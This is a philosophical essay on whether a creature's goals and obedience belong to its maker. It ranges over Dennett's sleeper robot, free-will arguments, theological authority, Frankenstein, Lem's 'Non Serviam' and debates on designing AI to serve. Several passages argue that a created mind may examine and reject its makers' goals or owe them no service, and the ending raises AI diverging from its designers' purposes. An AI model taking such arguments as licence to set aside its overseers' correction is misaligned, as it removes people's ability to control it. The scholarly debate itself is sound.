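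Riedl's replacement test does not depend on what the designer knows. A human judge asks for a particular kind of work that meets certain conditions, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with a talking cat. A referee removes demands that would be unreasonable for an ordinary person. The judge adds one condition per round until the machine fails, and the machine's score is the average number of rounds it passes across many judges. This measures skill, but the machine earns its score by doing what other people ask, so even a very high score would not show that it wanted anything.

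### The sleeper and the robot

In philosophy, *intentionality* means being about something, as a belief can be about horses or a wish about rain. A shopping list is about eggs only because a shopper uses it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. Many philosophers think that human thoughts have *original* intentionality, which does not depend on anyone's use of them, and that machines have only the derived kind. If they are right, a machine's goals really belong to its makers.

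Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, attacks this contrast, starting with a coin checker in an American drinks machine. When it accepts a quarter, its internal state means "quarter", and when it accepts a metal slug, it makes a mistake. Somebody then ships it to Panama, where its new owners want quarter-balboas, which it cannot distinguish from American quarters. Nothing inside the device has changed, but the same internal state now means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter counts as a slug. Dennett's opponents accept this about a coin checker but say that human beings are different.

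His next machine is much more like us. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. Something has to power and protect the capsule for over four hundred years, and you can't rely on descendants who never met you. You could build a fixed installation in a good spot, but it couldn't move if someone decided to put a motorway there. So you build a giant robot, with the capsule inside, that can look for energy and move away from danger.

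You will be asleep, so the robot must make its own plans. It may have to compete with other people's robots for fuel or form alliances with them, and work out goals of its own, some of which may take a century to pursue. Another robot might persuade it to give up protecting you for a different cause. Dennett puts words such as "know" and "choose" in quotation marks when he describes the robot, because his opponents say it does not really know or choose anything.

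Dennett then applies his opponents' reasoning to human beings. They say that the robot, however clever, has only derived intentionality because somebody made it to serve a purpose. But in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins described animals, including us, as "survival machines" for genes, which cannot act quickly or think ahead for themselves. If being designed to preserve something else makes the robot's intentionality derived, ours is derived too. Yet we do mean and want things. Dennett concludes that derived intentionality can be as real as any, and that a robot could have goals in the same sense as we do.

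Most of Dennett's critics resist his inference from the robot to us by denying that evolution is enough like engineering. The inference is otherwise hard to reject, because Dennett gives the robot every ability his opponents might have asked for, including the ability to monitor and report on its own states.

### Rebelling against our genes

At the end of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins wrote that humans have the power "to turn against our creators", meaning the genes that built us and the ideas culture has put into us. He later gave contraception as an everyday example. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and couples who use contraception satisfy that desire without having them.

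Calling this rebellion is slightly misleading, because the couple have not given up the desire that evolution gave them. They are like the daughter in the printing firm, who goes into politics but keeps the pride in the family name that her mother taught her. Someone who takes a vow of celibacy comes closer to rebellion, because he acts against the desire itself.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed Dawkins's remark in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), using Dennett's sleeper as his model. Engineers on Earth can steer a nearby vehicle directly, but they have to give a vehicle on Mars general aims and let it decide for itself, because it would drive over a cliff before their signal arrived. Genes, he argues, control us in both ways. Reflexes and quick emotional reactions keep us on a short leash, while our ability to reason about general goals, such as comfort or standing among our neighbours,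 keeps us on a long one. An animal on a long leash can have interests that conflict with the copying of its genes. Stanovich thinks that when this happens, people should choose their own interests.

Stanovich also saw that culture can install goals that don't serve the people who hold them. An idea may spread because it leads people to pass it on. A man who resists a genetic urge for the sake of a slogan he has never examined has exchanged one installed goal for another. Because no one can choose every goal from scratch, Stanovich recommends examining our goals a few at a time while relying on the rest, as sailors might replace the planks of a ship at sea.

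People can use an ability for purposes it did not evolve to serve. Brains that evolved to plan hunts, for example, can also plan a life without children. So the fact that genes built the brain that examines our goals does not make our rejection of those goals the genes' work.

### Does human meaning come from evolution?

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the American philosopher John Searle defends original intentionality by distinguishing three ways of talking about thirst. When I am thirsty, I want water, whatever anyone says about me. The French sentence *j'ai soif* means that the speaker is thirsty because French speakers use it that way. When I say that my lawn is thirsty, I mean only that it looks as if it wanted water. Searle would say the same of the genes' supposed interests, and our wants could hardly get their meaning from something that only behaves as if it wanted anything.

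Dennett agrees that genes are stupid. They cannot reason or represent anything, he says, and they benefit from the design process without designing anything. He welcomes the idea that the chain of derivation ends in a mindless process, because otherwise we would need an original mind to explain all the others. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), he discusses a Victorian critic's complaint that, on Darwin's theory, one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how. Dennett thinks Darwin discovered exactly this.

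But if evolution has no meaning to pass on, it is odd to say that ours is derived from it. A critic can accept everything Dennett says about evolution and conclude that it produced the first creatures with meanings and purposes, which would make theirs original. The disagreement is then partly about what "derived" means.

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argue that natural selection cannot favour a trait for one reason rather than another when both reasons always occur together. Where frogs evolved, small dark moving specks were nearly always flies. Frogs that snapped at specks would have done as well as frogs that snapped at flies, so selection cannot determine which of the two a frog is after. An engineer could have said which was intended, but evolution has no intentions. Fodor infers that evolution can't be what makes our own thoughts about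 one thing rather than another. Dennett accepts that the question about the frog may have no answer and says the same holds in principle for human thoughts, which is hard to accept even for a thought as simple as wanting a glass of water.

A third opponent, Fred Dretske, was more generous to machines. According to Dennett, he allowed that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning but could not have it when it was created. The robot's first goals would belong to its engineers, and after some years in the world it might have meanings of its own. This view is attractive because it lets a creature gradually make its goals its own. Fodor asked when the learning period is supposed to end. Dennett added that if learning can produce original intentionality within one life, natural selection should be able to produce it over many generations. Fodor's objection is perhaps the weaker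 of the two, since children also become responsible without doing so on any particular day.

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett wrote that nobody disputes that our bodies come from a design process that tracks the "interests" of genes, and that biologists argue only about how much this matters. The quotation marks are important because a gene loses nothing it could mind when its last carrier dies childless, whereas the sleeper loses his life if the robot wanders off. So we have not disobeyed our genes, or defeated them as the robot could defeat the sleeper.

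The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a flexible creature can pursue goals quite different from the ones that explain why it exists. It gives no evidence about makers who watch what their creatures do and correct them. Evolution cannot detect a couple's use of contraception and correct it, though over many generations it may favour people who want children for their own sake. Writers on AI who treat evolution as a precedent for training have to allow for that difference.

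### Ernie and Professor Plum

The sleeper could not foresee what his robot would do. A better-informed maker could choose a creature's decisions as well as its goals. Philosophers have used examples of such makers to argue that a creature cannot be free if all its choices are determined.

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the American philosopher Alfred Mele describes a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its exact present state. She assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary, because she has worked out that it will grow into a man called Ernie who, at thirty, will think carefully, judge a certain act best and do it, causing the event. She never interferes again. Ernie has good judgement and self-control, he has examined his values, and nobody threatens him.

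One premise of Mele's *zygote argument* is that Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does, because of the way Diana made him. The other is that there is no difference that matters to freedom or responsibility between how Ernie's zygote came about and how any human zygote comes about in a deterministic universe. In both cases the laws of nature and the state of the world before conception settle everything the person will do. If both premises are true, nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible. Mele doesn't say that the argument proves compatibilism false, and he remains undecided about compatibilism.

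Derk Pereboom, who does reject compatibilism, reaches the same conclusion more gradually. He introduced his four-case argument in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and revised it in 2014. In every case Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage. He acts in character and wants to have the motive he acts on. He would respond to many reasons for doing otherwise, and he can understand moral reasons even though he often puts himself first. Pereboom chose these features so that Plum meets the main conditions compatibilists set for responsibility. The cases differ only in what determines how Plum reasons.

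| Case | What makes Plum reason selfishly enough to kill |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button that affects his brain just before he starts to reason |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life |
| 3 | His home and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic universe, with nobody planning the result |

Pereboom first judges that Plum does not deserve blame in Case 1. He then argues that nothing relevant changes when the scientists do their work decades earlier, when a community does it by training, or when nobody does it on purpose, so Plum isn't to blame in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision in each case.

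In the 2001 version of Case 1, scientists control Plum from moment to moment, and critics objected that he is hardly acting at all. In the 2014 version, the scientists press a button only once, which makes Plum easier to recognise as a person making a decision.

### What compatibilists say about the designed man

Michael McKenna's 2008 reply starts from Case 4. The dispute is over whether an ordinary person in a deterministic world can be responsible, so nobody should begin by assuming that he can't. If the question is open in Case 4 and no step between the cases makes a difference, it is open in Case 1 too. McKenna thinks a compatibilist should be ready to accept that Plum, and by the same reasoning Ernie, may be free. He asks us to remember how much Plum is like any other selfish man.

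Pereboom answers that ordinary life hides the causes of our decisions and Case 1 brings them into view, so our judgement about Case 1 should correct our judgement about Case 4. Each side can therefore start from the case that favours its view and use it to correct the judgement about the other. Suppose instead that a freak electrical storm, with no scientists involved, has exactly the same effect on Plum's brain as the button. Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum just as readily. Anyone who hesitates to do so was probably reacting in Case 1, at least partly, to the thought of other people using Plum, and nobody uses him in Case 4.

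Other compatibilists think that being responsible requires the right sort of history. Mele gave an example in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who has made herself hard-working over many years. Her colleague Beth is easygoing and likes it that way, until their dean has brainwashers give her Ann's values overnight. The next morning the two women care about the same things equally strongly, but the brainwashing bypassed Beth's own judgement. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in her devotion to work and that Beth is not.

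The verdict on Beth seems right, but it doesn't easily extend to creatures designed from the start. The dean overrode values Beth already had, whereas Ernie had no values for Diana to override, because he didn't exist before she made him. If a good history only has to be free of such overriding, Ernie has one. If it must also be free of anyone's design, no creature with a sufficiently skilful maker could be responsible, even if it reasoned better than we do. Anyone who holds the second view has to explain why Diana's plan matters so much when an identical zygote formed by accident would have grown into an identical man.

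Harry Frankfurt held that the history of a desire doesn't affect whether it is a person's own. In a 1971 paper he argued that people differ from simpler animals because they care which of their desires they act on. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. A willing addict is content to act on it, so the craving is his own in a way that the unwilling addict's is not. Frankfurt later said that if a manipulator gives someone a completely new character, that person is responsible for what he then does from it. We all get our characters from circumstances we did not choose, and Frankfurt thought it didn't matter whether somebody had planned them.

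On this view, Ernie's goals are his own as long as he wants to be the man who has them. Frankfurt also has to say that Beth's new devotion is hers by morning, which is much harder to believe. The old Beth would have objected, but nobody asked her. It may be best to treat the two cases differently, because replacing someone's values can wrong a person who already had her own, whereas a new creature has no earlier values to replace.

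### Is design different from upbringing?

All parents try to shape what their children want, and Pereboom's Case 3 relies on our seeing little difference between training and programming. One difference is that Diana knows exactly what Ernie will do, while the mother in the printing firm can only hope. This difference in the makers' knowledge affects how dangerous Diana would be as a mother, but it doesn't determine whether Ernie is deciding for himself.

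The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed a more important difference in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), which is about parents who might choose their children's genes. Parents raise a child largely by talking to her, and as she gets older she can reply. An adolescent can look back at what her parents wanted, argue with them and free herself from it. Habermas thought that she could not argue with a genetic programme, because her parents would have settled it alone before she existed.

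This describes upbringing at its best. A two-year-old cannot answer back either, and what she learns then may last longer than anything she hears at fifteen. People are also often free to ignore a genetic gift. If a mother chose genes that made her daughter good with numbers, the daughter could still prefer the violin. The important question is whether the creature can later examine the goal and act on what it finds. Both upbringing and design can allow this or prevent it.

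Design is more worrying because the designer may also control the faculty the creature uses to examine its goals. A maker could build a robot to serve him and to approve of serving him whenever it reflected on it. The maker could then easily satisfy Frankfurt's condition, and the robot's contentment would be almost no evidence that the goal was its own. We would learn more by finding out how the robot could respond to a good reason to stop serving. If it could not take in such a reason, its contentment would be no better evidence than Danielle's contentment with the black puppy, since she could not have wanted the blond one.

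A goal can therefore come from a maker and still belong to the creature, if the creature can examine it and then keep, change or reject it. The daughter might think hard about the family firm, hear the best case for leaving, and stay because she believes in the work. She might keep the pride her mother taught her but decide that honest dealing honours the family name better than the firm's long survival does. Or she might conclude that the pride was only vanity and give it up. In each case her mother supplied the goal, but the daughter made up her own mind about it. If her upbringing had left her unable to consider leaving, we would have good reason to call the goal her mother's, even if she never felt any pressure.

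A libertarian will say that this is not enough, because the mother and the genes may also have determined how the daughter would judge the goal. But if a goal belongs only to its ultimate source, it may not be the mother's either, since she may have got her pride in the firm from her own father.

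## Does making a being give the maker authority over it?

Suppose the daughter in the printing firm considers her mother's plan and rejects it. Her mother may still tell her that she has no right to leave, because she would not exist without her mother. The daughter can't answer this by showing that her goals are her own, because a creature with goals of its own might still have a duty to obey whoever made it.

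The mother is claiming *authority*, which is different from power. Hadsell (2024), in *Divine authority as divine parenthood*, illustrates the difference with a bully who threatens to beat up other students unless they hand over their lunch money. The students have a good reason to pay, but only because they want to avoid a beating. When someone with authority gives an order, the order itself is at least part of what makes it right to obey.

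An expert has no authority in this sense either. If a doctor tells me to take a pill, I should take it because it will cure me, and I would have the same reason if I had learned about the pill from a book. So God's power to punish and his perfect knowledge make it foolish to disobey him, but they don't by themselves give him a right to obedience. Many believers have thought that he has this right because he created us.

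### The potter and the clay

In Isaiah 45, God has chosen Cyrus, the king of Persia, to free the Jewish exiles in Babylon. Some of the exiles apparently disliked having a foreign rescuer. The prophet asks whether clay demands to know what the potter is making.

Paul takes up the image of the potter and the clay in chapter 9 of his letter to the Romans. An imagined objector asks why God still blames people, since nobody can resist his will. Paul answers that a pot cannot ask its maker, "Why did you make me like this?" The potter may make both a fine vessel and a common one from the same lump of clay. Paul says the potter has *exousia* over the clay, a Greek word that can mean either power or right. The King James Bible uses "power", and many modern translations use "right".

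A potter has authority over his clay, but clay is a poor model for a creature with duties. A potter may throw away a pot that cracks in the kiln, but punishing it would be silly. The image supports a maker's freedom to shape his material without explaining how the material could owe him anything. The objector Paul answers in Romans 9 was asking about blame, where people are least like clay. In Jeremiah's version of the image, God says he will change his plans for a nation if it changes its conduct, which clay cannot do.

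### Locke's workmanship argument

The English philosopher John Locke turned the image into an argument about property. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), included in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Founding Documents*, he calls human beings "the Workmanship of one Omnipotent, and infinitely wise maker" and therefore God's property. He concludes that because people belong to God, nobody may destroy himself or harm another person's life, health, liberty or possessions.

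If making something gives the maker ownership, though, parents seem to own their children. The royalist writer Sir Robert Filmer had claimed something close to this. He held that everyone is born the subject of the father who begot him, and he traced the power of kings to Adam's power over his children. Locke answered him in the *First Treatise*, in the chapter *Of Adam’s Title to Sovereignty by Fatherhood* (Standard Ebooks).

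The only argument Locke could find for fathers' power over their children was that fathers give them life. He replied first that a person who gives something away does not always have a right to take it back. He then denied that fathers give life. He wrote that anatomists who had spent their lives dissecting bodies admitted they didn't understand many of the parts, and that a ploughman understood far less. He argued that anyone who claims to have made his child should be able to list the parts and their uses, explain how the child thinks, and mend it when it is out of order.

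Locke added that nobody could make such a thing without designing it, and that most fathers have nothing in mind beyond "satisfying his present appetite". He thought even couples who want children do little more towards making them than Deucalion and his wife, who in Greek myth repopulated the earth by throwing stones over their heads. Finally, he argued that the mother does at least an equal share of the work, so if making a child gave power over it, the father would have to share that power with her.

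Locke did allow that someone who could really fashion a living creature and put a soul into it might have "some pretence [claim] to destroy his own workmanship", though he thought only God could do this. Engineers who built a thinking machine would meet one of his conditions, because they would intend to build it. They might not meet the other, because Locke would not count people as the makers of an engine if they couldn't explain how it thinks. In *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, a part of his 2026 encyclical on artificial intelligence, Pope Leo XIV observes that developers "cultivate" today's AI systems more than they build them. They set up a framework in which the intelligence grows, and its internal workings remain largely unknown. Locke's point about the mother applies too, since thousands of people may have had a share in producing such a system, and they need not agree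 about what it should do.

The knowledge condition is still a strange basis for a child's freedom. It implies that parents who learned enough biology could gain a claim over their children that other parents lack. It is also stricter than what we require for property, since a farmer owns his wheat without knowing how a seed grows. Locke's first reply, that giving life does not include a right to take it back, is better, but it seems to count against God's claim too. To keep that claim, Locke would have to say that God has only lent us our lives.

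### Nozick's difficulty and Okin's reduction

Locke also thought that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or just waste his juice. He also pointed out that anyone who believes people own what they make has to explain why parents don't own their children. Nozick held that once a person exists, he has claims even against people who created him in order to violate those claims. A couple could not justify enslaving their son by saying that they would otherwise not have had him.

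Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher, argued in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that Nozick was not entitled to this conclusion. On his theory, a person who makes something from materials she has rightfully acquired is entitled to it. A woman owns her body, receives sperm as a gift or buys it, and makes a child by her own efforts, so by Nozick's principle she owns the child. Everybody has a mother, so everybody starts life as someone else's property. Okin concluded that the theory contradicts its own starting premise that people own themselves, because they can't if their mothers own them.

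A defender of Nozick can reply that the principle covers only things, and that nobody can acquire a person by making one. This preserves self-ownership but gives up the workmanship argument. If making a person never gives the maker ownership, a company that made one would thereby lose its title to what it had made.

### Gratitude, property and submission

Some defences of God's authority put less weight on making as such. Swinburne (1996), in *God and Morality*, argues that we have a duty to thank and please our benefactors, whether or not there is a God. If God exists, he is our greatest benefactor, because he made us from nothing, keeps us in existence, and sustains everyone else who helps us. Obeying a benefactor's commands is an obvious way to please him, so God's commands can turn an optional act into a duty. For example, only a command from God could oblige people to worship together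 on Sundays rather than Tuesdays.

Swinburne supports this by comparing God with parents, who can create a duty to do the shopping by telling a child to do it. He means parents who nurture and educate their children, not merely biological parents. So in his example, parents get their authority from bringing up the child. He also thinks authority has limits. Parents may not make a child serve them day and night, and he suggests that a God who chooses to create free, rational beings thereby limits his right to control their lives.

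The American philosopher Mark Murphy doubts that gratitude produces authority. As Hadsell reports the argument, suppose a friend saves my life and gratitude requires me to give her my baseball cards. The cards are still mine until I hand them over. Similarly, gratitude might require me to put myself under God's authority, but if I refuse, I am ungrateful and still not under it. Swinburne could answer that gratitude requires the particular acts God commands, with no separate step of submission. But then a polite request would bind us as much as a command. If the friend who saved my life asks me for a lift to the airport, I ought to drive her, but I don't owe her obedience.

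Swinburne has also argued from property. The owner of a thing may tell people who borrow it how to use it, and everything we use belongs to God. This is plausible for borrowed things, but to cover our whole lives it needs Locke's claim that we ourselves belong to God. Hadsell objects that even if God owns me, it doesn't follow that I have to do what he says. His ownership would mean that nobody may take me from him or stop him from doing what he likes with me. Similarly, a farmer's ownership of a horse gives his neighbours a duty not to steal it, but doesn't give the horse a duty to pull his cart.

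*How Many Slaves Does God Have?* (2025) finds no clear basis in scripture for the idea that all human beings are God's slaves. It examines the idea through Lactantius, one of the first Christian writers to defend it, who lived under emperors whom Romans regarded as both master and father of a household. This suggests that the idea's early defenders borrowed their picture of God's rights from a human institution that few people would now defend, though it does not refute the idea.

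Murphy (2002), in *An Essay on Divine Authority*, rejects the arguments from property and gratitude, along with arguments from God's perfection and from scripture. He concludes that God has authority only over those who have submitted to him, although everyone has decisive reason to submit. Dodsworth (2011), in *Understanding Divine Authority*, compares this to joining the army, since a drill sergeant's orders bind only people who have enlisted. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has to enlist, whereas Murphy thinks a person who refuses to submit to God is at least irrational.

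Murphy explains submission with the rule against drinking to excess. The rule doesn't specify how much is too much, so a man might let his wife decide. Once he has accepted her as the judge, her decision gives him a new reason to stop. Dodsworth agrees that someone could submit to God in this way but doubts that Murphy has shown why everyone must. Most people manage vague rules case by case, and many of God's commands, such as "Honour your father and your mother", are vague too. Dodsworth thinks love is a better basis for submission because it gives a Christian who loves God a moral reason to submit to his will. That reason would not apply to people who do not love God, who presumably include rebels.

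If Murphy is right, a maker has no right to a creature's obedience until the creature submits. A creature that says "I will not serve" before then disobeys, and may be foolish or ungrateful, but it does not violate any right of its maker to be obeyed.

Hadsell defends God's authority over everyone by deriving it from God's duties. Someone who causes a child to exist has created a vulnerable person and must look after the child, just as a driver who injures someone must help the victim. To do this, parents need the authority to choose the child's meals and take the child to the doctor. Hadsell holds that God likewise has a duty to enter into a relationship with the people he makes. They are not yet holy enough for one, so God needs the authority to educate them through commands. On this view, a command that does not help make us holy has no authority, even if it comes from God.

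Some theists will deny that God has duties to anyone. Hadsell replies that God might owe it to himself to act lovingly, and that this would be enough for his argument. But an adult can look after a small child by picking it up and shutting the gate, which requires only a right to interfere. Hadsell therefore has to show that God also needs us to have a duty to obey. He argues that God does, because God cannot form a person's character by force.

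Swan (2026) argues in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?* that parenthood is the wrong model for God's relationship with adults. He says God deals with mature people mainly through covenants, although Scripture often compares God to a parent. Locke thought parents lose their authority once a child can reason. Hadsell answers that some parental duties last for life, and that God's task of making people holy takes at least that long.

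His account would give human makers rather limited authority. A company that built a vulnerable mind would have authority to do what caring for it required, but no right to its labour, because the authority comes from the mind's needs.

### Brecka's test

We can test these arguments by considering thinking machines. In *Creatures and creators*, Brecka (2025) asks what artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of human intelligence, would owe to the people who made it. If we think it would have no duty to worship us, that is some evidence that our duty to worship God, if we have one, does not come from his having made us. Brecka says the same about gratitude, and the reasoning extends to obedience. A reader who is certain that creatures owe their creator worship might instead conclude that the machines should worship us.

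We can also apply the test to what a maker owes its creature. If human beings would have to promote the welfare of a mind they had made, it is harder to say that God has no such duty to us, and harder to explain the suffering in the world. If God has no such duty, perhaps we would have none to the machines.

Very few people would expect a machine to worship its programmers. Programmers are not much like God, since they are not perfectly good or wise, they often build things for money, and their machines keep working without them. But most of these differences support Murphy's argument. Someone who says that we owe God obedience because he is good, or because he sustains us, is no longer relying on creation alone.

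Creation out of nothing is the exception, because it is a way of making. A theist can say that only a maker who supplied everything has a right to obedience, and that we can learn nothing about such a maker from engineers, who rearrange silicon and electricity they found in the world. This position is consistent, but it would be more convincing if the theist explained why supplying the material matters so much, since a creature usually cannot tell whether its maker created its material or found it.

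The intuition behind the test may also be unreliable. The test requires people to imagine a machine that can have duties, which is hard to keep in mind. They are likely to think instead of something like the machines they know, which they don't believe could owe anything to anyone.

### Professor Dobb and the electricity bill

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a case much closer to God's in *Non Serviam* (1971). The title is Latin for "I will not serve", words traditionally attributed to Satan. Lem wrote the story as a review of an imaginary book by a Professor Dobb, who creates persons inside a computer. They have no bodies and live in a mathematical world that Dobb provides. He can watch them but they cannot detect him, and the machine keeps them in existence from moment to moment.

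Over many generations, these persons develop philosophy and argue about whether they have a creator and what they would owe him. One of them, Adan, argues that a God who wanted them to believe in him could have given them certainty. Since he hasn't, he cannot justly punish doubt or reward a correct guess. If he did, he would not be perfectly just, and they would owe him no service. Adan concludes that they should decide how to treat each other without reference to a creator, whether or not he exists.

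Adan doesn't know that he has a creator, Dobb, but his argument would be just as good if he did. Dobb agrees with him. He doesn't think having made these persons entitles him to their love or service. He could add an afterlife to the program and reward his admirers in it, but he would be ashamed to. He admits that the university will one day make him switch off the computer, and he intends to delay this for as long as he can.

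The argument depends mainly on justice, so it would not persuade an Ash'arite, who denies that creatures can judge God's justice. It is also weak against a God who asks for thanks without threatening anyone. But Lem's story lacks several of the differences that made Brecka's test easy to dismiss. Dobb designed the persons' world, and they depend on him completely, yet it still seems wrong to say that they must serve him.

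The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one person *dominates* another if he can interfere in that person's choices at will and with impunity, even if he never does. A slave is therefore dominated even by a gentle master. By this definition Dobb dominates the persons in the computer, however kind he is, and God would seem to dominate everyone. Job complains of something similar when he says that he must plead with his own judge and that no umpire could lay a hand on them both (9:15, 33). A theist can answer that a perfectly good God could never misuse his power. Human makers can't say this about themselves. Other people can restrain them, as courts restrain parents, but Dobb's creatures have nobody to appeal to.

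### What the creature may demand

The title page of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) quotes Adam's complaint in *Paradise Lost*: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay to mould me man?" Milton's Adam then rejects his own complaint, because he would not accept this excuse from a disobedient son and because he had accepted the good things of Eden along with God's conditions. Shelley's creature was given nothing like Eden, since Victor Frankenstein, the student who makes him, runs away in disgust on the night the creature comes to life.

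Before that night, Victor looks forward to a new species that will bless him as its creator. He thinks no father could deserve his child's gratitude so completely. He is wrong to expect thanks merely for making something, and he overlooks his own duties to what he makes. By the time they meet on a glacier above Chamonix, the creature has learned to speak and read, people have driven him away wherever he went, and he has killed Victor's young brother. He doesn't deny that Victor is his "natural lord and king", and he offers to be mild and obedient if Victor will do his part. He wants a companion of his own kind.

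Victor thinks that making the creature entitles him to its gratitude, but the creature thinks that making it gave Victor duties, and that he can have its obedience in return for performing them. This is close to Hadsell's view that a maker's duties come first, and even closer to a covenant. The creature's argument is convincing as far as it goes, because a father who abandoned his son at birth has little right to give him orders years later.

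Victor Frankenstein agrees to make a companion for his creature but destroys her before she is finished, partly because he fears that the pair would have children. The creature then tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master; obey!" He means only that he has the power to ruin Victor's life, as he goes on to do, and that power gives him no right to Victor's obedience.

Near death, Victor admits that he had a duty to secure his creature's happiness as far as he could. He still thinks he was right to refuse the companion, because he owed more to his fellow human beings. A maker's duty can have limits like this, and nobody has to expose other people to disaster to satisfy a creature's demand. But Victor had no such excuse for deserting the creature earlier. The creature had harmed nobody by then, and if Victor had stayed, he would probably have had to endure little besides his own disgust.

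### Beings made to want to serve

Frankenstein's creature wants things that his maker will not give him. A more careful maker might create a being that wants only to serve. Such a being would never resent its orders and might serve without needing them.

Steve Petersen, an American philosopher, defended designing robots that want to serve us in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) and *Designing People to Serve* (2012). He imagines robots that want to do our laundry as naturally as we want to eat. Petersen argues that even if such a robot is a person, with as much moral standing as we have, making it need not wrong it, because it does what it most wants to do. He adds that we have not taken a better life from it, since the same robot would not have existed with other desires. Like Frankfurt, he does not think it matters that somebody planned those desires.

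Petersen is right that this is different from ordinary slavery, in which a master forces a person to act against their wishes. But his argument seems to allow too much. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), imagine a conscious probe whose designers have made it want to fly into the sun, sending back some scientific data and dying happily. If the probe has the moral standing of a human being, this looks wrong even though it would volunteer eagerly, because its makers have given it a false idea of what its life is worth.

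Schwitzgebel and Garza propose two rules for designing any AI with that standing. It should have self-respect, meaning that it appreciates its own value and does not treat its interests as trivial compared with ours. It should also be free to examine the values its designers gave it and adopt others. The first rule rules out the probe but perhaps not the laundry robot, since a self-respecting person can enjoy ironing. The second is a bigger problem for Petersen, because a robot that can reconsider whether to do the laundry may one day stop. Its makers would then be in the position of Sartre's Jupiter, who made Orestes free but still wanted his service.

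Adam Bales goes further in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), arguing that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. A defender of Petersen will object that the servant, like Mele's Ernie, had no earlier will for the designers to override. The designers could still wrong the servant by making it unable to consider good reasons for leaving, because they would be removing a choice for their own benefit. If it can consider such reasons and still prefers to stay, the complaint is much weaker. Its life need not be bad, even though the designers' motives may be.

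Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, would avoid the problem by not building machines to which we would owe anything. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), whose title she later regretted, she argues that robots are tools that people own and are responsible for. She suggests, for example, that robots should have backups, so that nobody has to choose between saving a robot and saving a person from a fire. Building machines to which we had obligations, she argues, would divert care and money from people who need them and let companies blame their machines for their own actions.

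This is good advice if we can follow it, but makers might not know that they had built something with interests, or might build it anyway because it was useful. Under this rule they would have been wrong to build it, but the creature would already exist, and Nozick's point would apply. It would have claims against its makers whatever they had meant it to be.

### If there is nobody to obey

All these arguments about duty assume that the creature is someone. Pope Leo XIV denies this of present AI systems in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching), published in May 2026. He writes that these systems "do not undergo experiences" and feel neither joy nor pain. In his view, they have no moral conscience because they don't judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. He adds that they can imitate sympathy and understanding but don't understand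 what they produce, and that their learning is a statistical adjustment to data and feedback, without inner growth.

If Leo is right, such a system cannot have a duty to obey its makers, and they cannot wrong it by making it serve. It cannot rebel either, because it has no conscience with which to reject a command. Leo therefore places responsibility on people, from those who design and develop a system to those who use it and rely on its decisions. Bryson wants us to build machines to which we owe nothing, and Leo thinks all our existing machines are of this kind.

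Leo also warns that statements about AI can quickly go out of date, and he says the internal processes of these systems are still largely unknown. A critic may ask how he can then be so sure that none of those processes involves experience. His confidence seems to rest more on what the machines lack than on what happens inside them. They lack, for example, a body and a life among other people in which they could come to know love or work from within. Someone who thinks the right sort of processing is enough for experience will not accept that experience requires these things.

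A machine without a conscience cannot disobey its makers, but it can fail to do what they built it for, as a slow clock does. It might even diverge from their purposes, if a system that feels nothing can have a goal that guides what it does.

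## Would an intelligence that can rewrite itself keep its first goals?

A machine that feels nothing can still beat its maker at a game. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living beings), thought this helped somewhat to explain an old religious problem. His *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) notes that in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost* the Devil plays a game against God for human souls. But the Devil is one of God's creatures and seems to get every possible move from God, so he would be a fool to play. If the conflict is real, Wiener argues, God is not omnipotent and might lose. Wiener accepted this because he took "omnipotence" to be a reverent way of saying "very great power", though Aquinas would have denied that there was any such game.

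Wiener then asks whether any creator, "even a limited one", can play a significant game with his own creature. An inventor who builds a machine to play against is a limited creator. A game of noughts and crosses would not be significant, because people know the best move in every position. An omniscient God would find chess and checkers just as dull, but in 1964 nobody had fully worked out either.

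Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers. As Wiener describes it, the program scored every legal move by a weighted combination of factors such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board. If a program's weights never change, a trick that beats it once will always beat it. Samuel's program reviewed its past games and adjusted its weights so that positions common in games it had won scored higher and positions common in games it had lost scored lower.

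Wiener mentions 9, 4 and 4 as possible weights for command, mobility and pieces. With these weights, a move that gains two pieces and one point of mobility scores 12, and a move that gains one point of command scores 9. If the program changes its weights to 10, 3 and 2, the scores become 7 and 10, and it plays the second move instead of the first.

After a day or so of this, the program beat Samuel fairly consistently for quite some time. By his own account he was no expert, and with some instruction and practice he could win again. Some people said Samuel had built all of the machine's intelligence into it. Wiener agreed in one sense, but replied that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he would have had no trouble beating it.

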